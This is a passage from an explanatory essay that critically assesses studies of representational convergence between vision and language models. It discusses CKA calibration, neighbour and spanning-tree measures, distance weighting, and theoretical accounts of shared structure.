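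The table shows whether similarity grows as the models improve. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on CKA, so the vision and language models do share some global geometry, but calibration removes most of the evidence for growth. The Procrustes figures come from only 48 pairs, because the measure is slow to calibrate. A measure mathematically identical to linear CKA fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on those 48 pairs, so the small differences between the CKA and Procrustes rows mean little.

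Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the networks agree on how close neighbours are. They used CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which gives weight only to very close pairs when its width is small. At a width of 0.1, the calibrated scores fell to about zero, but this is weak evidence of disagreement. At that width, two patterns 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.000004, and two patterns 1 apart have practically none. Unless the patterns are very close together, both networks' similarity tables have ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, whatever the exact distances, so the raw scores were near 1.

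The twelve language models all date from 2023 or earlier. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend with capability continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. They also found that a vision model and a language model remain much less similar to each other than two models of the same kind are.

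### Separating scale from distance

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers all pairs of items instead of only close ones, and it uses the sizes of the distances instead of only which items are neighbours. Either difference could explain why CKA's trend disappears. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures to separate the two differences.

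| | Which items are related | Whether their distances agree too |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | The same, with each shared neighbour weighted by how well its distances agree |
| Global | Share of spanning-tree links in common | The same, with each shared link weighted by how well its lengths agree |

To calculate the weights, each network's distances are first divided by their 90th percentile. Each shared neighbour or link then has two rescaled distances, one from each network, and its weight is the ratio of the smaller to the larger, raised to the power 1/τ. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one distance is 90% of the other, the weight is 0.9 when τ is 1, 0.35 when τ is 0.1, and 0.00003 when τ is 0.01.

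The road networks show what to expect. (The table divides by the longest distance instead, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Spanning-tree score against the road | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| τ = 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| τ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |

You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items, model families and kind of calibration, again with 204 pairs. All pairs scored above chance on both unweighted measures, and scores generally rose with model size. The weighted scores fell at nearly the same rate at both scales as τ decreased. At τ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted score, and the spanning tree kept 83%, 35% and 5%.

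Much of this fall comes from the formula. Suppose the mismatch between two networks' distances varies across shared neighbours, with small mismatches the most common and an average of about 17%. (More exactly, the logarithm of the ratio follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16.) The formula would then give 86%, 38% and 6%, almost exactly what You and colleagues found. The same average mismatch therefore accounts for nearly the whole decline, though only roughly, because the reported figures are calibrated scores.

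You and colleagues acknowledge that stricter weights must lower the scores. Their main evidence is that the trend with model size also weakens. They measured this trend by averaging the rank correlations between size and score within each model family.

| Which models grow, and the measure | Unweighted | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, neighbours | 0.913 | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.293 |
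| Language models, spanning tree | 0.770 | 0.645 | 0.388 | 0.128 |
| Vision models, neighbours | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.363 |
| Vision models, spanning tree | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.722 | −0.174 |

The last column is the least informative. The tree has 1,023 links, and at that setting the score keeps 0.2% of its unweighted value. Even if two networks shared half of the links, the total weight of those links would equal about one full link, so the ranking of the models would depend largely on chance. At τ = 0.1 the scores depend on many more links. There, larger language models score barely higher on distances, while larger vision models improve almost as regularly as they do without the weights. The claim that distances converge less is therefore better supported for growth in language models than in vision models.

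Passing the significance tests also doesn't establish that two networks agree about distances. At τ = 0.001, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on weighted neighbour overlap, but shuffling the items destroys the shared neighbours as well as the distances. Two networks that share many neighbours can therefore beat the shuffled scores even if their distances to those neighbours agree no better than chance. A sharper test would keep the shared neighbours fixed and shuffle only the distances among them.

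The pattern does not depend on using straight-line distance. You et al. repeated the analysis with distances adjusted for how the activations spread out around each item, and the scores at τ = 0.1 fell further, to 26% and 20%. They also found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

### How global the spanning tree is

You et al. conclude that agreement about relations extends from local neighbourhoods to the global scale. The spanning tree is global in that it connects all the items, but most of its links may be short. Kruskal's algorithm always keeps the link between an item and its nearest neighbour, because the item is still unconnected when the algorithm reaches that link. One link can be the nearest-neighbour link of at most two items, so with 1,024 items, at least 512 of the 1,023 links join an item to its nearest neighbour.

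A network could therefore score well on the global measure largely by getting close neighbours right. This may be why the two unweighted measures ranked the 204 pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). Showing that the agreement is global would require scoring only the links that join distant groups of items. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures just one form of global structure.

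### What this implies for the ordinal grade

Neighbour overlap and spanning trees depend only on the order of the distances, so the two-by-two design compares part of the ordinal grade with the metric grade. It does not test the topological grade, because neighbour overlap and spanning trees can both miss a broken loop.

The evidence also falls far short of showing a full ordinal match. The 1,024 items form 523,776 pairs. Each item's ten nearest neighbours and the links of the tree involve at most about 2% of these pairs, and the order among the rest affects neither score. Among the road networks, for example, Network 2 matches the order of all the road's distances and Network 3 does not, but both have a perfect unweighted score, which falls sharply when distances count.

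Gröger and colleagues' results for larger neighbourhoods add a little evidence. At *k* = 100, neighbour lists cover up to a fifth of all pairs, and the scores' correlation with capability is still 0.79. But in the graphs, the larger models' scores level off at this size, so most of the improvement is in the very closest neighbours.

RSA with Spearman's rho would test the order of all the distances, but Gröger and colleagues do not include it in their comparison of trends. The Triplet Similarity Index would also be suitable. Soares and colleagues prove that, without ties, its average score for unrelated representations is one half, whatever their width or the number of items. Until someone applies such a measure to the same pairs of models, the best description is that vision and language models increasingly share the order of distances near each item, though only in part.

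### Evidence for a closer match

Other work suggests that networks share more than neighbours. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word in a language model's vocabulary, the direction in a layer's activation space that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. It does the same for each class in an image classifier. These vectors are mostly the same in vision and language models up to a rotation. Rotations preserve distances, so this resemblance is metric.

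This doesn't contradict the other studies, because it compares one vector per word instead of one pattern per input. Distances between patterns reflect all the variation in a layer, including variation that later layers ignore, whereas the word vectors reflect only directions that affect the output. If content depends on what later processing uses, the word vectors may be better to compare.

The researchers also took a word's vector from a text-only language model, rotated it and added it to a vision–language model's representation of part of an image. The vision–language model then named a different object in that part of the image. A shared direction therefore had a corresponding effect in both networks. But the vision–language model had also learned to produce text, so this is weaker evidence about networks that only process images.

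Yamins and Nayebi give a theoretical reason to expect close matches. They consider two networks that solve the same task and are related by a linear map with a shift at two adjacent layers. If solving the task requires every unit in the first of these layers, each unit in one network must correspond to a single unit in the other. In ReLU networks, this is because each unit's response has a kink where its input crosses zero. A linear map cannot remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks must coincide. If a layer has 100 units and no network can solve the task with fewer than 80, at least 80% of the units must match.

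Even a perfect match of this kind need not be metric, because paired ReLU units can differ in scale. In the earlier example of towns' eastward and northward positions, suppose two networks each have one unit for each direction, but the northward unit is ten times as strong in one of them. Every unit has a partner, yet the CKA is only 0.71. The theorem also applies only to networks with the same task, and vision and language models have different tasks.

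### Why separately trained networks might agree

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, use artificial languages to explain shared neighbourhoods. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, and rules replace every symbol with two at each of four levels, producing sixteen words. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules for the lower ones. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same upper levels, which stand in for meaning, and different lower levels, which stand in for vocabulary and local grammar.

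The best way to predict the next word in such a language is to work up from the words so far to the hidden symbols above them, then back down to the next word. Doshi and colleagues built a theoretical network that does this, one step per layer. Its middle layers contain the upper levels, so a sentence and its translation should be most alike there. Transformers trained on the artificial languages showed this pattern, as did OLMo-3-7B, a real language model, with English and Polish sentences. The similarity fell when the languages shared fewer levels. It also appeared between two networks that had each learned only one of the languages.

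Their main measure is how highly one representation's nearest neighbours rank by distance in the other, so it belongs to the ordinal grade. They chose it partly because neighbour overlap depends on the number of items. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but the closest 0.001% of a million, which is a much finer test.

The theory also suggests why distances might agree less than neighbours. The middle layers keep information about the particular language because the network uses it to choose the next word. If this information adds the same amount to every squared distance, it keeps their order but changes their ratios, as noise does. The amount may differ between networks, so distances in two networks can have the same order but different ratios. In practice the amount would also vary between pairs of sentences, which would disturb the order too.

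Doshi and colleagues distinguish this similarity from alignment, in which two languages also use the same directions within a network, so a decoder trained on one language works on the other without retraining. Measures that ignore rotation cannot detect alignment. Alignment appeared only when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the languages.

### Agreement between networks and content

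In these artificial languages, researchers know that the networks agree because the same hidden levels produced both sets of sentences. Real networks can agree for other reasons, and they can share a structure that the world lacks. If an atlas wrongly prints town D between B and C, and two networks learn the road from texts that copied it, both could misplace D in the same way and match each other perfectly at every grade.

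Architecture is another possible cause of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, and trained models only 0.612, so much of the similarity may come from the design that transformers share. Among the trained models, similarity was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the models reach an answer. This is evidence that the models take in a problem in similar ways, but little evidence of whether they solve it correctly.

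This explanation is less plausible for a vision model and a language model, since an image and its caption have no pixels or words in common. But people chose which photographs to put on Wikipedia and wrote the captions. Both networks could reflect human habits of grouping and describing things, and those habits might not match how the things themselves are related.

If two networks' distances each have a correlation of at least 0.9 with the same target's distances, their correlation with each other must be at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle and angles obey the triangle inequality. Similarly, two networks that each share at least 80% of their nearest neighbours with the target must share at least 60% with each other. A score below these minimums shows that at least one network matches the target less closely than assumed, but a higher score doesn't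 show that either network matches it that closely.
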